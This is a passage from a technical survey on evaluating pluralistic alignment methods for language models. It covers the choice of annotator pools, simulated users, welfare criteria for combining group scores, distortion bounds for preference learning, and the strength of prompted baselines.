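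Community Alignment deals with this by showing some prompts to many people. It contains 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. Annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but Zhang and colleagues avoid calling it representative because it doesn't match the countries' populations on education or region.

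They reserve that word for a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries. The survey exposed a problem that better sampling of people can't solve. Each participant chose between replies that the researchers curated to express different values, for example a religious and a secular response to someone's loss. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the English replies of 21 language models clustered around secular values and individual self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. When a model produced four replies in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values, according to a GPT-4o judge. Asking a single model to write four replies representing diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

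The replies on offer therefore limit what annotators can reveal, as answer options do in a survey. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on preferences for each set of values. Models trained on ordinary replies beat the originals only about half the time, while those trained on the more varied replies won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the options matter for training, but not that people would prefer the trained models.

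### Whether a different rater pool changes the winner

In PRISM, the ranking of models changed a good deal depending on whose judgments were counted. Compared with the overall ranking of 21 models, llama-7b fell seven places among participants in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven among those in Africa. Some of this movement probably comes from chance and from what people chose to talk about. Even random samples of 100 participants ranked the top ten models in noticeably different orders.

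Kirk and colleagues then repeatedly drew a sample of participants, selected the model that the sample rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other people. In the United States, samples of 100 men selected models that suited the population less well than those selected by representative samples of 100. Samples of 100 white participants selected models that suited the population slightly better on average but suited non-white participants less well.

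More recent evidence is more limited and shows a smaller effect. Jha used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between replies from six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons, so Jha focused on the 2,885 where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too. On these, the crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups' judgments still produced the same ranking of the six models, because the reversals largely cancelled out.

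Jha argues that this should not reassure anyone whose model has a small lead. When the pool was switched, the change in the gap between two models had a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. That gave two of the models, which were 0.8 points apart, a 38% chance of swapping places, and it would give a 2-point lead about a 22% chance of reversing. For a ranking of ten evenly spaced models, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would move, but this extrapolates from six models in a single-author preprint. Jha also doesn't compare the experts with a second group of experts, so some of the reversals may be noise that any two small pools would show.

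A large lead will usually hold when the annotators change, but a lead of a point or two needs to be tested with the people the claim is about. Item-level results need more care however large the lead is, because a reward model learns from individual comparisons. Judgments that flip between annotator groups can cancel out in a ranking and could still affect the model's training.

### How PERSONA and PersonalLLM create ground truth

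The participants in the datasets above can't rate replies from new methods. PRISM's participants, for example, finished their task in December 2023. Simulated people can rate any reply at any time, which is why two of the best-known testbeds use them.

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2025), in *PERSONA*, created 1,586 invented Americans. They started from individual census survey records, added personality traits and values, and had GPT-4 fill in details such as lifestyle and discard profiles that contradicted themselves. The preferences came from a separate procedure, using questions from PRISM:

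1. GPT-4 answers a question without seeing any profile.
2. GPT-4 reads a persona's profile and rewrites the answer to suit that persona.
3. The dataset records the rewrite as the persona's preferred answer.

Repeating this for 200 questions per persona produced the 317,200 feedback pairs. The persona's preference for the rewrite in the third step is an assumption, although an evaluator playing the persona chose the rewrite 96% of the time.

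In this design, the correct answer is always the rewrite, so a pooled model could do well by learning what GPT-4's rewrites look like, without learning anything about the personas. Pairing a rewrite for one persona with a rewrite for another would be a better test. The original design also favours methods that use GPT-4 to imagine users, which is the evaluator bias described in the first section.

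Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, avoided written personas. They collected eight strong replies to each of 10,402 prompts and scored them with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user i is a weighted mixture of those models,

R_i(x, y) = Σ w_ib RM_b(x, y),

where RM_b is the score from reward model b and w_ib is the weight that user i gives it. One setting controls how the weights are drawn. At low values, most users are close to copies of a single reward model, and at high values they all become similar. (Dong and colleagues' comparison in the previous section used a simpler version with single reward models as users.) There is a risk of evaluator bias here too, because a method that represents users as mixtures of a few shared reward functions has the same structure as the test.

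There is a strong case for using simulated users during development. Zollo and colleagues could create 10,000 past users and 1,000 new ones for a single experiment, and another team can rerun it with the same users. Researchers also know each simulated user's true weights, so they can check whether a method recovered them, which is impossible with real people. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users closely resemble humans. They compare the testbed to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that included the rather artificial task of telling 120 dog breeds apart and still led to methods that worked elsewhere.

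### How well simulated people match real ones

The most obvious difference between simulated users and people is consistency. A user defined by a formula makes the same choice every time, whereas the ten people in the repeat-judgment study described earlier made the same choice in only 68% of cases. Methods that learn from a few examples will therefore look better with simulated users than they would with people. Researchers can reduce this bias by flipping some simulated choices at random, at a rate taken from a human study.

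Stereotyping is harder to fix. In PERSONA, GPT-4 decides what an elderly widow or a young engineer would want to read, and Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that it may do this less well for marginalized groups. To check GPT-4's choices, they asked 80 people to imitate 20 personas, four to each, and compared their choices with those of language models playing the same roles. The paper reports substantial agreement between GPT-4 and the participants in one passage, but says in another that Llama 3 and Mistral Large agreed with them more and that GPT-4's accuracy was relatively low. None of the participants was the person described, so even perfect agreement would only show that people and models imagine a persona in the same way.

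Simulation can also understate how much people differ. Zollo and colleagues used a reward model to judge replies on behalf of 1,000 written personas. A majority of the personas preferred the same reply for nearly 90% of prompts, compared with about half for their own mixtures. This suggests that written personas can be too uniform, but the mixtures are simulated users too, so the result doesn't show how often real people would agree.

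Comparisons with real people also suggest that models' output varies too little. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, a level of agreement that no sizable group of Americans would show. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026), Harry Potter fan fiction written by five small and mid-sized open models covered an average of 47% of the range of human stories, while an equally large sample of other human stories covered 89%. Making the output more random narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The researchers didn't ask the models to play particular people, so the study only suggests that a simulated crowd would also be too uniform.

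Zollo and colleagues compared PersonalLLM's simulated users with survey respondents on the OpinionQA questions. The simulated users obtained a representativeness score of 0.839 for the American public, higher than any language model in the original study. The score is 1 minus the distance responses would have to move along the answer scale to match the public's, as a fraction of the greatest possible distance. Random answers can score almost as high. If people split 40/30/20/10 over four options, for example, choosing at random scores 0.83. For Americans earning less than $30,000, the simulated users scored 0.838, while ada, an early OpenAI model with no training on human feedback, scored 0.833. The result is therefore weak evidence that the simulated users are realistic. It also concerns the population as a whole, so it can't show that any one simulated user behaves like a person.

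A better test would compare simulated choices with those of real people. PRISM contains participants' self-descriptions and ratings, but PERSONA used only its questions, not its participants. A team could give a model each participant's profile, ask it to choose between replies that the participant had rated, and compare its choices with the participant's own. As a control, a pooled model should predict the same choices. If the simulation does no better than the pooled model, it has captured nothing particular to that person. Until a simulator passes a test like this for the group in question, a win on simulated users supports only a claim about the simulator, and a claim about people still needs human judgments.

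### What to report about the reference group

Most of the necessary details fit in half a page:

- who made the judgments, and whether they gave their own preferences or guessed someone else's;
- where and when the team recruited them, in which languages and for what pay;
- how many people the team excluded, by what rule, and how this changed the composition of the sample;
- the sample's composition next to that of the target population, with the weights and the source of the population figures;
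- the comparison between methods with and without weights, and for each group separately, with the number of people behind each figure;
- who or what wrote the replies that people chose between;
- for simulated users, the model, the full prompt or formula, and how well their choices matched those of real people.

Some of this can go in a machine-readable file. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes a format with a field for annotator demographics and uses DICES to illustrate it.

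The data release should also keep each person's ratings separate, under an anonymous identifier and with as much demographic detail as privacy allows. Jha wanted to include HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, but its publishers had released only combined scores, so nobody can tell whether its raters disagreed. With individual ratings, a reader in a city where most people drive can apply that city's weights and check whether the winning method still wins.

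## Combining many people's scores into one result

Weighting annotators to match a city's population sets how much each group counts. Evaluators also need a social welfare criterion, which is the rule that turns many people's scores into one number. This rule determines how far a gain for one group can make up for a loss to another.

Suppose three methods answer questions about the streets plan for two groups, which make up 70% and 30% of users. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 1.

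| | Group 1 (70%) | Group 2 (30%) | Mean | Nash | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.90 | 0.30 | **0.72** | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Method Y | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.66 |
| Method Z | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | **0.68** |

Each method comes first on one criterion, so the team behind any of the three could truthfully report a win.

### Three formulas and the family they belong to

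Let v_g be the average score of group g and w_g its share of users, with the shares adding up to 1. The three criteria are:

- utilitarian mean: Σ w_g v_g
- Nash welfare, a weighted geometric mean: Π v_g^(w_g)
- egalitarian minimum: the smallest v_g

For method X, the mean is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.72, and Nash welfare is 0.90^0.7 × 0.30^0.3 = 0.65. Under the mean, a point gained by one user cancels a point lost by another, whoever they are. Nash welfare depends on proportional changes, so halving the second group's score lowers Nash welfare as much as cutting the first group's score by about a quarter. A method therefore can't easily make up for a very low score in one group with high scores in another. The minimum depends only on the worst-served group's score.

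Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, treat all three as members of one family. Their version gives every party equal weight. With population shares, the formula becomes

W = (Σ w_g v_g^α)^(1/α),

where α is at most 1 and sets how much extra attention low scores receive. The mean is the case α = 1. As α approaches 0 the formula turns into Nash welfare, and as it falls towards minus infinity it turns into the minimum. In the example, Y wins for every α from about −37 to 0.72. X and Z win only near the two ends, which is a good reason to take Y seriously even if nobody can agree on the right α.

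All three formulas start from group averages here, so even the minimum over groups won't show that some car owners may be very badly served while the average car owner is doing fine. The minimum over individuals would show this, but the comparison's result could then depend on one careless annotator.

### What each formula assumes about comparing people

Every criterion depends on an assumption about whether one person's 0.6 means the same as another's. If the second group had scored on a scale from 0 to 2, every number in its column would double, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

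| | Group 1 | Group 2, doubled | Mean | Nash | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Method Y | 0.72 | 1.32 | **0.90** | **0.86** | **0.72** |
| Method Z | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Y now wins on the mean and on the minimum as well. For the mean, doubling a group's scores has the same effect on the ranking as doubling its weight, so the second group counts as if it made up 46% of users instead of 30%. The minimum changes because it compares the two groups' scores directly, and after the doubling the first group has the lower score under both Y and Z.

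The Nash ranking stays the same because the doubling multiplies every method's result by the same number, 2^0.3, or about 1.23. Nash welfare therefore doesn't require the two groups to share a unit of measurement.

Nash welfare does require a meaningful zero. Suppose the second group's scale had run from 1 to 2, which adds 1 to each of its original scores. Nash welfare is then 1.00 for X, 0.93 for Y and 0.89 for Z, so X wins. The second group's original scores for X and Y (0.30 and 0.66) differ by a factor of more than two, but 1.30 and 1.66 differ by a factor of only about 1.3. The ranking by mean doesn't change, because every method's mean rises by 0.30, but X now has the highest minimum too.

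| | Needs a common unit | Needs a common or meaningful zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | No |
| Nash welfare | No | Yes, for each group |
| Minimum | Yes | Yes |

Preference data usually don't determine where zero falls on a person's reward scale. In the Bradley-Terry model, choice probabilities depend only on the difference between two rewards, so adding a constant to all of a person's rewards leaves those probabilities unchanged. Zhong and colleagues add such a constant to keep every value positive, as Nash welfare requires, and note that a different constant may change which policy is best. A team that reports Nash welfare computed from a reward model should therefore report the constant it added.

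Sometimes there is a natural zero point. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures each person's welfare relative to choosing between the two options at random. For a reward model that predicts paired choices, the equivalent zero would be 50% accuracy. But a pooled model can easily do worse than chance for people with unusual tastes. Their scores are then negative and Nash welfare is undefined, although measuring the same accuracies from 0% would give an ordinary-looking number.

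Wojtowicz and colleagues justify their choice of the mean with an argument from economics. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if society's preferences over risky prospects satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, and society is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, then those preferences must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, however, and as the doubled column shows, choosing units is equivalent to choosing weights.

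In practice, a routine data-processing step often sets the unit. With raw scores, raters who use the whole rating slider have more influence over the mean than raters who stay near the middle. Rescaling each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1 removes that extra influence, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Accuracy has a similar problem even though a percentage point is the same size for every group, because a wrong guess about tone probably matters less to people than a wrong guess about whether they can reach their front door.

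### Why votes hide how much people care

Many evaluations record only which reply people chose, so there are no scores to combine. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyzes how far a method can fall short of the maximum average utility when it has only these choices to work from. In the paper's model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every reply and chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing one reply over another are β times the difference in their utilities.

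The number β measures how reliably people choose the reply that is better for them. At β = 0 they choose between the two replies at random, and at very high β they almost always choose the better one, even when the difference is small.

The distortion of a method is the highest average utility any model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model the method produces. Gölz and colleagues take the worst case over all possible populations and allow unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 2 means that in some population the method achieves only half the highest possible average utility.

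To reconstruct their central example with numbers, suppose that β = 5 and that 20% of users get a utility of 1 from reply A and nothing from any other reply. The remaining 80% get 0.1 from each of the other replies and nothing from A. The first group votes for A 99.3% of the time, and the second votes for it 38% of the time. A therefore wins 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.38, or about half, of its comparisons. The other replies also tie with one another, so every pair splits about evenly. But A's average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for every other reply.

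This doesn't show up in the votes because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens out as preferences get stronger. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the chance of a vote only four times as far from 50%. All the replies have identical records, so collecting more votes won't show which one is A.

The exact penalty, shown in the third column below, is (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β). If each user supplies only one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a lower distortion. The last column applies the same choice formula to two methods compared head to head, and gives the highest win rate a method can have while its average utility is lower than the other's.

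| β | Chance of choosing a reply that is better by the whole scale | Lowest distortion a method can guarantee | Highest win rate for the worse method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 50.5% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 53% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 63% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 74% |

For example, at β = 5, suppose a new method lowers utility by one point for 26% of users and raises it by 0.35 for the other 74%. Average utility falls very slightly, but the method wins 63% of comparisons. The problem gets worse when voters are more reliable, because the win rate reflects how much people care only through their occasional wrong choices. If everyone always chose the reply that was better for them, a method could win nearly every comparison and still lower average utility.

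It's hard to say which row describes real annotators. In the small repeat-judgment study discussed earlier, people seemed to report even strong preferences correctly only about 85% of the time. That would put β near 1.7 if a strong preference spans the whole utility scale, and near 3.5 if it spans half. The unavoidable distortion would then be between 1.2 and 1.9. This estimate rests on ten people and a rough formula, but it suggests that the alarming results for very large β may not apply to real annotators.

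### What the theorems say about training methods

Gölz and colleagues compared standard RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which skips the reward model. NLHF treats training as a game between two models and looks for one whose replies win at least half the time, on average, against those of any rival. (The name refers to Nash equilibrium, a concept from game theory, and not to Nash welfare.)

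Training normally also limits how far the model can drift from its starting point. The usual measure is KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and trained models assign to each reply.

| | No limit on drift | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β for large β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially in β, or without any bound |
| NLHF | About β/2 for large β | About β/2 for large β |

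NLHF's guarantee matches the formula above exactly, so it is the best possible in this setting. It holds for any population, starting model, limit on drift and way of choosing which replies to compare. The proof uses the fact that an NLHF model at least ties with every other model within the same drift limit, including the one with the highest average utility. This limits how much higher that model's average utility can be.

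RLHF can do much worse because a single reward model can't fit every comparison when users disagree. Suppose nearly all the training comparisons involve reply C, and few compare replies A and B directly. The reward model will fit the comparisons with C well but may rank A and B in the wrong order. That error doesn't matter if C wins anyway. It does matter if the starting model almost never produces C and training can't move it far enough to start doing so, because training will then favor the worse of A and B.

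Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) report in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that Oko and colleagues later proved a bound proportional to β for a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. The bound applies when both replies in every comparison come from the starting model, which rules out the mismatch in the example. The exponential failure is therefore mainly a risk when training on comparisons of replies that the model would rarely write.

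A team that claims higher average utility than pooled training should probably include NLHF among its baselines. But the theorem concerns the worst-case population, so it doesn't show that NLHF does better than RLHF on an ordinary one.

### Guarantees for groups

NLHF's guarantee covers the population's average, so it guarantees nothing for car owners in particular. Brodkey and colleagues extended it to groups that the researchers name in advance. Their method, GLHF, guarantees the same distortion factor for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. It still needs only one comparison per user, but it requires knowing each user's groups both in training and in use. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite reply, that group's distortion approaches 1.

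The guarantee compares each group's score with what it would get from its own best option, the single mixture of replies that would give its members the highest average utility. This is a different target from the lowest group score. Suppose the best possible score is 0.70 for group A, perhaps because its members answer inconsistently, and 0.95 for group B. One method scores 0.68 for A and 0.70 for B, and a second scores 0.67 for A and 0.93 for B. The first method has the higher minimum but leaves B 0.25 below its best possible score, while the second leaves neither group more than 0.03 below.

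Group Robust Preference Optimization, a training method from 2024, has a similar weakness. According to Brodkey and colleagues, it minimizes the largest training loss of any group, so a group whose loss is below the maximum can still be far from its own best. For evaluation, the minimum score is the better choice when the absolute level matters, for instance if a score below 0.5 means people get harmful advice. Distance from each group's own best is fairer to the methods when some groups are harder to serve than others, but it requires estimating that best, and a poor estimate will distort the result.

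Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF in two small studies. The first used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The researchers simulated one comparison from each person's ratings and measured utility from the ratings of people left out of training. In the second, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the distortion of the worst-off group, averaged over many runs.

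| | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

These runs assumed that people always choose the option they rated higher, a case in which the theory gives no guarantee. With β = 4, the advantage over the two methods without groups was about as large. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at some of the data, so that study's exact figures deserve some caution.

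The last row is the most useful for designing comparisons. Both methods that ignored groups raised the average utility of all coffee drinkers, but their worst-group scores were lower than the score from serving coffees at random. A paper that compared GLHF only with NLHF would have reported an improvement of 0.20, whereas the improvement over no training at all was 0.04. On the sky question the random policy did very badly, partly because two of the six answers were wrong, so a team can't assume it knows which simple baseline will be hardest to beat.

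### What comparisons alone can support

An evaluator with only pairwise votes can report how often people preferred one method to another. The theorems show that winning more often isn't evidence of higher average utility unless the win rate is high or people's preferences are similar in strength. Gölz and colleagues apply this to Chatbot Arena, which fits a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone's votes. Its top-ranked model could in principle deliver about β times less average utility than another model on the list. They also worry about the site showing new and highly ranked models more often, because the ranking can be very sensitive to which pairs people see. Neither point shows that the actual ranking is badly wrong.

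Nash welfare and the minimum are even harder to determine from votes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), compares a reply that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The means are equal, but Nash welfare is 2 for the first and 1.73 for the second. With one vote per person, a divided population can look like an indifferent one, as Amira and Ben did, so an evaluator can't determine from the votes which reply scores higher on either criterion.

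Pooling votes can also hide a compromise option. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half the population values three options A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Every pair of options ties in the pooled votes, and all three have the same mean value. If we know which half each vote came from, we can estimate each half's values and see that B has the highest Nash welfare and the highest minimum value.

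A ranking can also depend on which methods are included. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-duplicates can change a Bradley-Terry ranking, which follows average win rates when every pair gets the same number of votes. Suppose method A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 55%. The average win rates are 52.5% for A, 55% for B and 42.5% for C, so B ranks first. If the team behind A enters a second version that performs identically, both versions average 51.7% and B falls to 50%, so the two versions of A tie for first even though no voter's preferences have changed. A team that enters several variants of its own method should therefore show the ranking with only one of them included, or report each head-to-head result.

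Collecting slightly more data from each person can solve much of this. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per person are enough, under mild conditions, to recover the different types of voter in a population and how common each is. A team could then compute any of the three criteria. Asking people to choose the best of three replies has a similar effect, and the time someone takes to decide gives some indication of how much they care. Repeating comparisons also helps, since people are less consistent when they care less. These methods work only if the dataset records which judgments came from the same person. Numerical ratings are the simplest alternative, although they bring back the question of whether everyone uses the scale the same way.

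An evaluator who has group labels but no ratings can still reasonably report the win rate within each group and the lowest of those rates. The paper should call the lowest rate the worst-group win rate, not the welfare of the worst-off group.

### Training for one criterion and scoring on another

Suppose a team trains a new method to maximize the minimum score and gets method Z from the first table. Its baseline is method X, trained in the ordinary way to maximize the mean. The new method leads by 38 points on the minimum (0.68 to 0.30), but the baseline leads by 4 points on the mean, which is what it was trained for. If the team retrains the baseline with more weight on the second group, it gets method Y, which has a minimum of 0.66. So 36 of the 38 points came from changing the objective, and only 2 came from the new method.

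The results in *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) can be divided in the same way. The method aims to improve reward models for people with uncommon preferences without making them worse for everyone else. It trains a specialist model for each preference group, then trains a single model to reproduce the specialists' judgments. The paper tests it on a version of PersonalLLM in which the minority is the 15% of simulated users whose preferences have the least support, and on DSP, a dataset with five types of preference, three of which are each held by 5% of users. The figures are percentages of choices predicted correctly.

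| | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Personalized model | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Personalized model, extra weight on minorities | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

Zhao and colleagues highlight PAFO's lead over the pooled model on minority accuracy, 18.3 points on PersonalLLM and 43.0 on DSP. Most of that lead comes from personalization, which PAFO shares with the model in the table's second row. Giving minorities extra weight, a simple change that serves the same goal, adds about 3 points on each dataset. PAFO beats this reweighted baseline by 1.7 points on both, and the table gives no margins of error. To their credit, Zhao and colleagues included the reweighted baseline, which makes this comparison possible.

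They also tested a model that received further training on minority data alone. On DSP, its accuracy was 82.7% for minorities, well above PAFO's, but 49.4% for the majority, no better than guessing. Ranking the methods by minority accuracy alone would have put it first. Taking the lower of the two group scores reveals the problem on DSP. On PersonalLLM, however, this model's lower score is 74.5% and PAFO's is 75.0%, so the difference between the models is clear only when the scores for each group are reported separately.

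The objective itself can fairly be considered a max-min method's contribution. If all other methods train for the mean, a paper makes a real finding when it shows how badly this serves some groups and that a different objective can fix it. Retraining the baseline for the minimum may also be impossible because the data contain no group labels, in which case a method that works without them deserves credit.

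Comparing a max-min method with a baseline trained on the average score can show that the choice of objective matters, but not that the new algorithm optimizes that objective better than a simple alternative would. Zhong and colleagues separate the statistical problem of learning what each party wants from the moral problem of choosing how to combine those wants. A paper should state which of the two it claims to improve, because readers may otherwise mistake a large gain from a new moral choice for a technical advance.

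The most convincing remedy is to retrain the baseline for the same criterion. Often the team only needs to give extra weight to the group with the lowest score on validation data (examples kept apart from both training and the final test) and repeat until that score stops rising. If the team lacks the resources for full retraining, it can at least use the criterion to choose among the baseline's existing settings and saved versions. It should also keep the mean-trained baseline in the table, because the difference between the two baselines shows the effect of changing the objective.

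When the team can't retrain the baseline, it should report every group's score together with the mean, Nash welfare and the minimum, and say which criterion each method's designers had in mind, so that readers can apply their own. If an application needs a single winner, the team can set a floor and choose the method with the highest mean among those that keep every group above it. With a floor of 0.60, method Y wins the example with a mean of 0.70. The floor is a moral choice too, but it is easier to debate than α. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that training can follow the same principle, maximizing the mean while limiting how much any person or group loses.

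The choice of criterion makes no difference when one method scores higher for every group, because that method wins on the mean, Nash welfare and the minimum, whatever the groups' sizes. PAFO scores 0.9 to 2.3 points higher than the reweighted baseline in all four columns. If these small differences persist in repeated runs, they are better evidence for the method than the 43-point lead.

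## Building prompted baselines: instructions, personas and examples

If a prompt serves car owners as well as a specially trained model does, the city has no reason to pay for training. Many papers therefore include a baseline labelled "prompting", but the label can mean anything from one added sentence to a page of someone's past decisions. Readers learn little from a win over that baseline unless they know which prompt the researchers used.

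### Seven prompts of increasing strength

The prompts below all concern the car-free streets question. The last column names the trained methods that each one should compete with.

| Baseline | Sample prompt | Test it against |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | "Should the city expand car-free streets?" | Every method, as a floor |
| Request for pluralism | "Set out each position that many residents hold on car-free streets, with its best argument. Don't pick one." | Overton methods such as Modular Pluralism |
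| One-line persona | "Answer as a car owner in this city would." | Models fine-tuned with group labels |
| Detailed profile | "Answer as this resident would: 58, drives a van for work, cycles at weekends, worries about deliveries." | Reward models that read a written profile |
| Fixed examples | "Here are ten survey answers that most car owners gave. Which answer would most of them give to this new question?" | Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on the group's answers |
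| Retrieved examples | "Here are this resident's five past choices on the most similar questions. Which reply would she choose now?" | Per-user reward models |
| Inferred profile | "Describe what this resident cares about, judging from these 20 choices." A second prompt then uses the description. | Methods that turn a user's history into a list of numbers, such as Variational Preference Learning |

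Each prompt contains more information than the last, but a longer prompt can do worse than a shorter one, so a team should run every prompt up to the one that uses the same kind of information as its own method. If the method trains on residents' past choices, beating a one-line persona may only show that past choices are useful. The next section covers this problem.

Retrieval by topic selects the most similar past choices, but these may be ones on which everybody agrees, which give the model no information about how this resident differs from her neighbours. An inferred profile is shorter and easier to check than a list of choices, but the model may leave out an important detail or fill a gap with a stereotype.

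### How Modular Pluralism beat a one-sentence prompt

The comparison between Modular Pluralism and prompting shows how much the baseline can matter. Feng and colleagues built the community models in *Modular Pluralism* (2024) by fine-tuning six copies of Mistral-7B, a small language model, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. In the prompted baseline, the main model received only an added instruction, such as "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives," without any comments from the community models.

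To test Overton pluralism, the researchers used Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists the values at stake in many everyday and moral situations. For each listed value, a separate model checked whether any sentence in an answer implied it. Modular Pluralism covered 27.8% more values than the strongest baseline on LLaMA2-13B and 50.3% more on ChatGPT, the two main models. Human judges and GPT-4 also preferred its answers to those from the prompt.

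The steering tests suggest that the prompt was weak. On OpinionQA, ChatGPT picked a demographic group's most common answer 48.9% of the time with the extra instruction and 53.1% without it. Modular Pluralism reached 56.4%, which is 7.5 points above ChatGPT with the instruction but only 3.3 points above ChatGPT without it. In a Value Kaleidoscope test with three possible answers, LLaMA2-13B with the prompt had a balanced accuracy (the average over the three answers) of 34.7%, about the same as chance. These problems are visible because Feng and colleagues reported every baseline, but neither result shows how well a well-written prompt could have done.

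### The re-test on health questions

A year later, *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on health questions with eight models and a prompt almost identical to the original. The Overton test used 1,649 situations, such as refusing a vaccination, and the same kind of scoring. The table shows the percentage of listed values that the answers covered. The paper uses "aligned" for the chat versions, which are trained to follow instructions, and "unaligned" for the base versions, which are trained only to continue text.

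| | Chat, no instruction | Chat, prompt | Chat, Modular Pluralism | Base, prompt | Base, Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 22.7 | 14.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 28.1 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 27.5 | 16.6 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 26.3 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 23.9 | 18.6 |
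| LLaMA2-70B | 20.8 | 23.7 | 18.3 | 23.9 | 12.6 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 17.4 | 18.5 |

The one-sentence prompt beat Modular Pluralism with all eight chat models, by an average of 30.5% to 20.1%. In the paper's table, Modular Pluralism beat the prompt with the base versions of LLaMA3-8B and ChatGPT, and also beat the no-instruction baseline with the chat version of LLaMA3-8B. This contradicts the paper's text, which says that both baselines beat Modular Pluralism on every model, chat and base. The base results matter less for judging prompts, because base models never learned to follow instructions.

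Longer answers may explain part of the prompt's lead, because the scoring model checks one sentence at a time and each extra sentence is another chance to match a value. With the chat models, prompted answers averaged 13.2 sentences and Modular Pluralism's averaged 8.5, or about 2.3 points of coverage per sentence for both. Length probably doesn't explain the whole lead, since later sentences in an answer tend to repeat values that earlier ones covered. With LLaMA2-7B, a simpler baseline that used only one community model produced answers of the same average length as Modular Pluralism's but covered 19.6% of values, compared with 15.4% for Modular Pluralism.

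Shetty and colleagues also asked people and GPT-4 to compare 100 pairs of ChatGPT's answers. People judged Modular Pluralism more favorably than GPT-4 did, but the prompt still did best against it among the baselines.

Modular Pluralism did better at matching distributions. On moral dilemmas, its answer probabilities were closer to the target than the prompted model's for four of the seven chat models with published scores for both. But the base models, with no instruction, came closer still for six of the seven. Chat training makes a model put much more of its probability on one answer, so it matches a divided population less well. The dataset also sets the target for ambiguous dilemmas at 50/50, so a model that splits its probability evenly scores well on them even if it has no information about people's opinions. Anyone testing a distributional method should therefore include the base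 model as a baseline. Asking the chat model to estimate the percentages directly is another baseline that takes little effort.

### Whether the medical subject explains the reversal

Defenders of Modular Pluralism can reply that its community models were trained on news and social media, not on text from patients or nurses. Shetty and colleagues accept that the method wasn't built for health. In an example about someone donating their only kidney, none of the community models' comments mentioned autonomy or religious belief, so the main model had nothing on either to summarise.

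Together, the community models' comments covered 47.8% of the listed values, but the final answers never covered more than about 25%. Much of the loss therefore seems to happen when the main model condenses six comments into a short answer. Shetty and colleagues attribute this mainly to the main model favouring some comments because of their position in the prompt. They also tried community models trained on cultural material from different continents, which improved coverage by at most 2.5 points.

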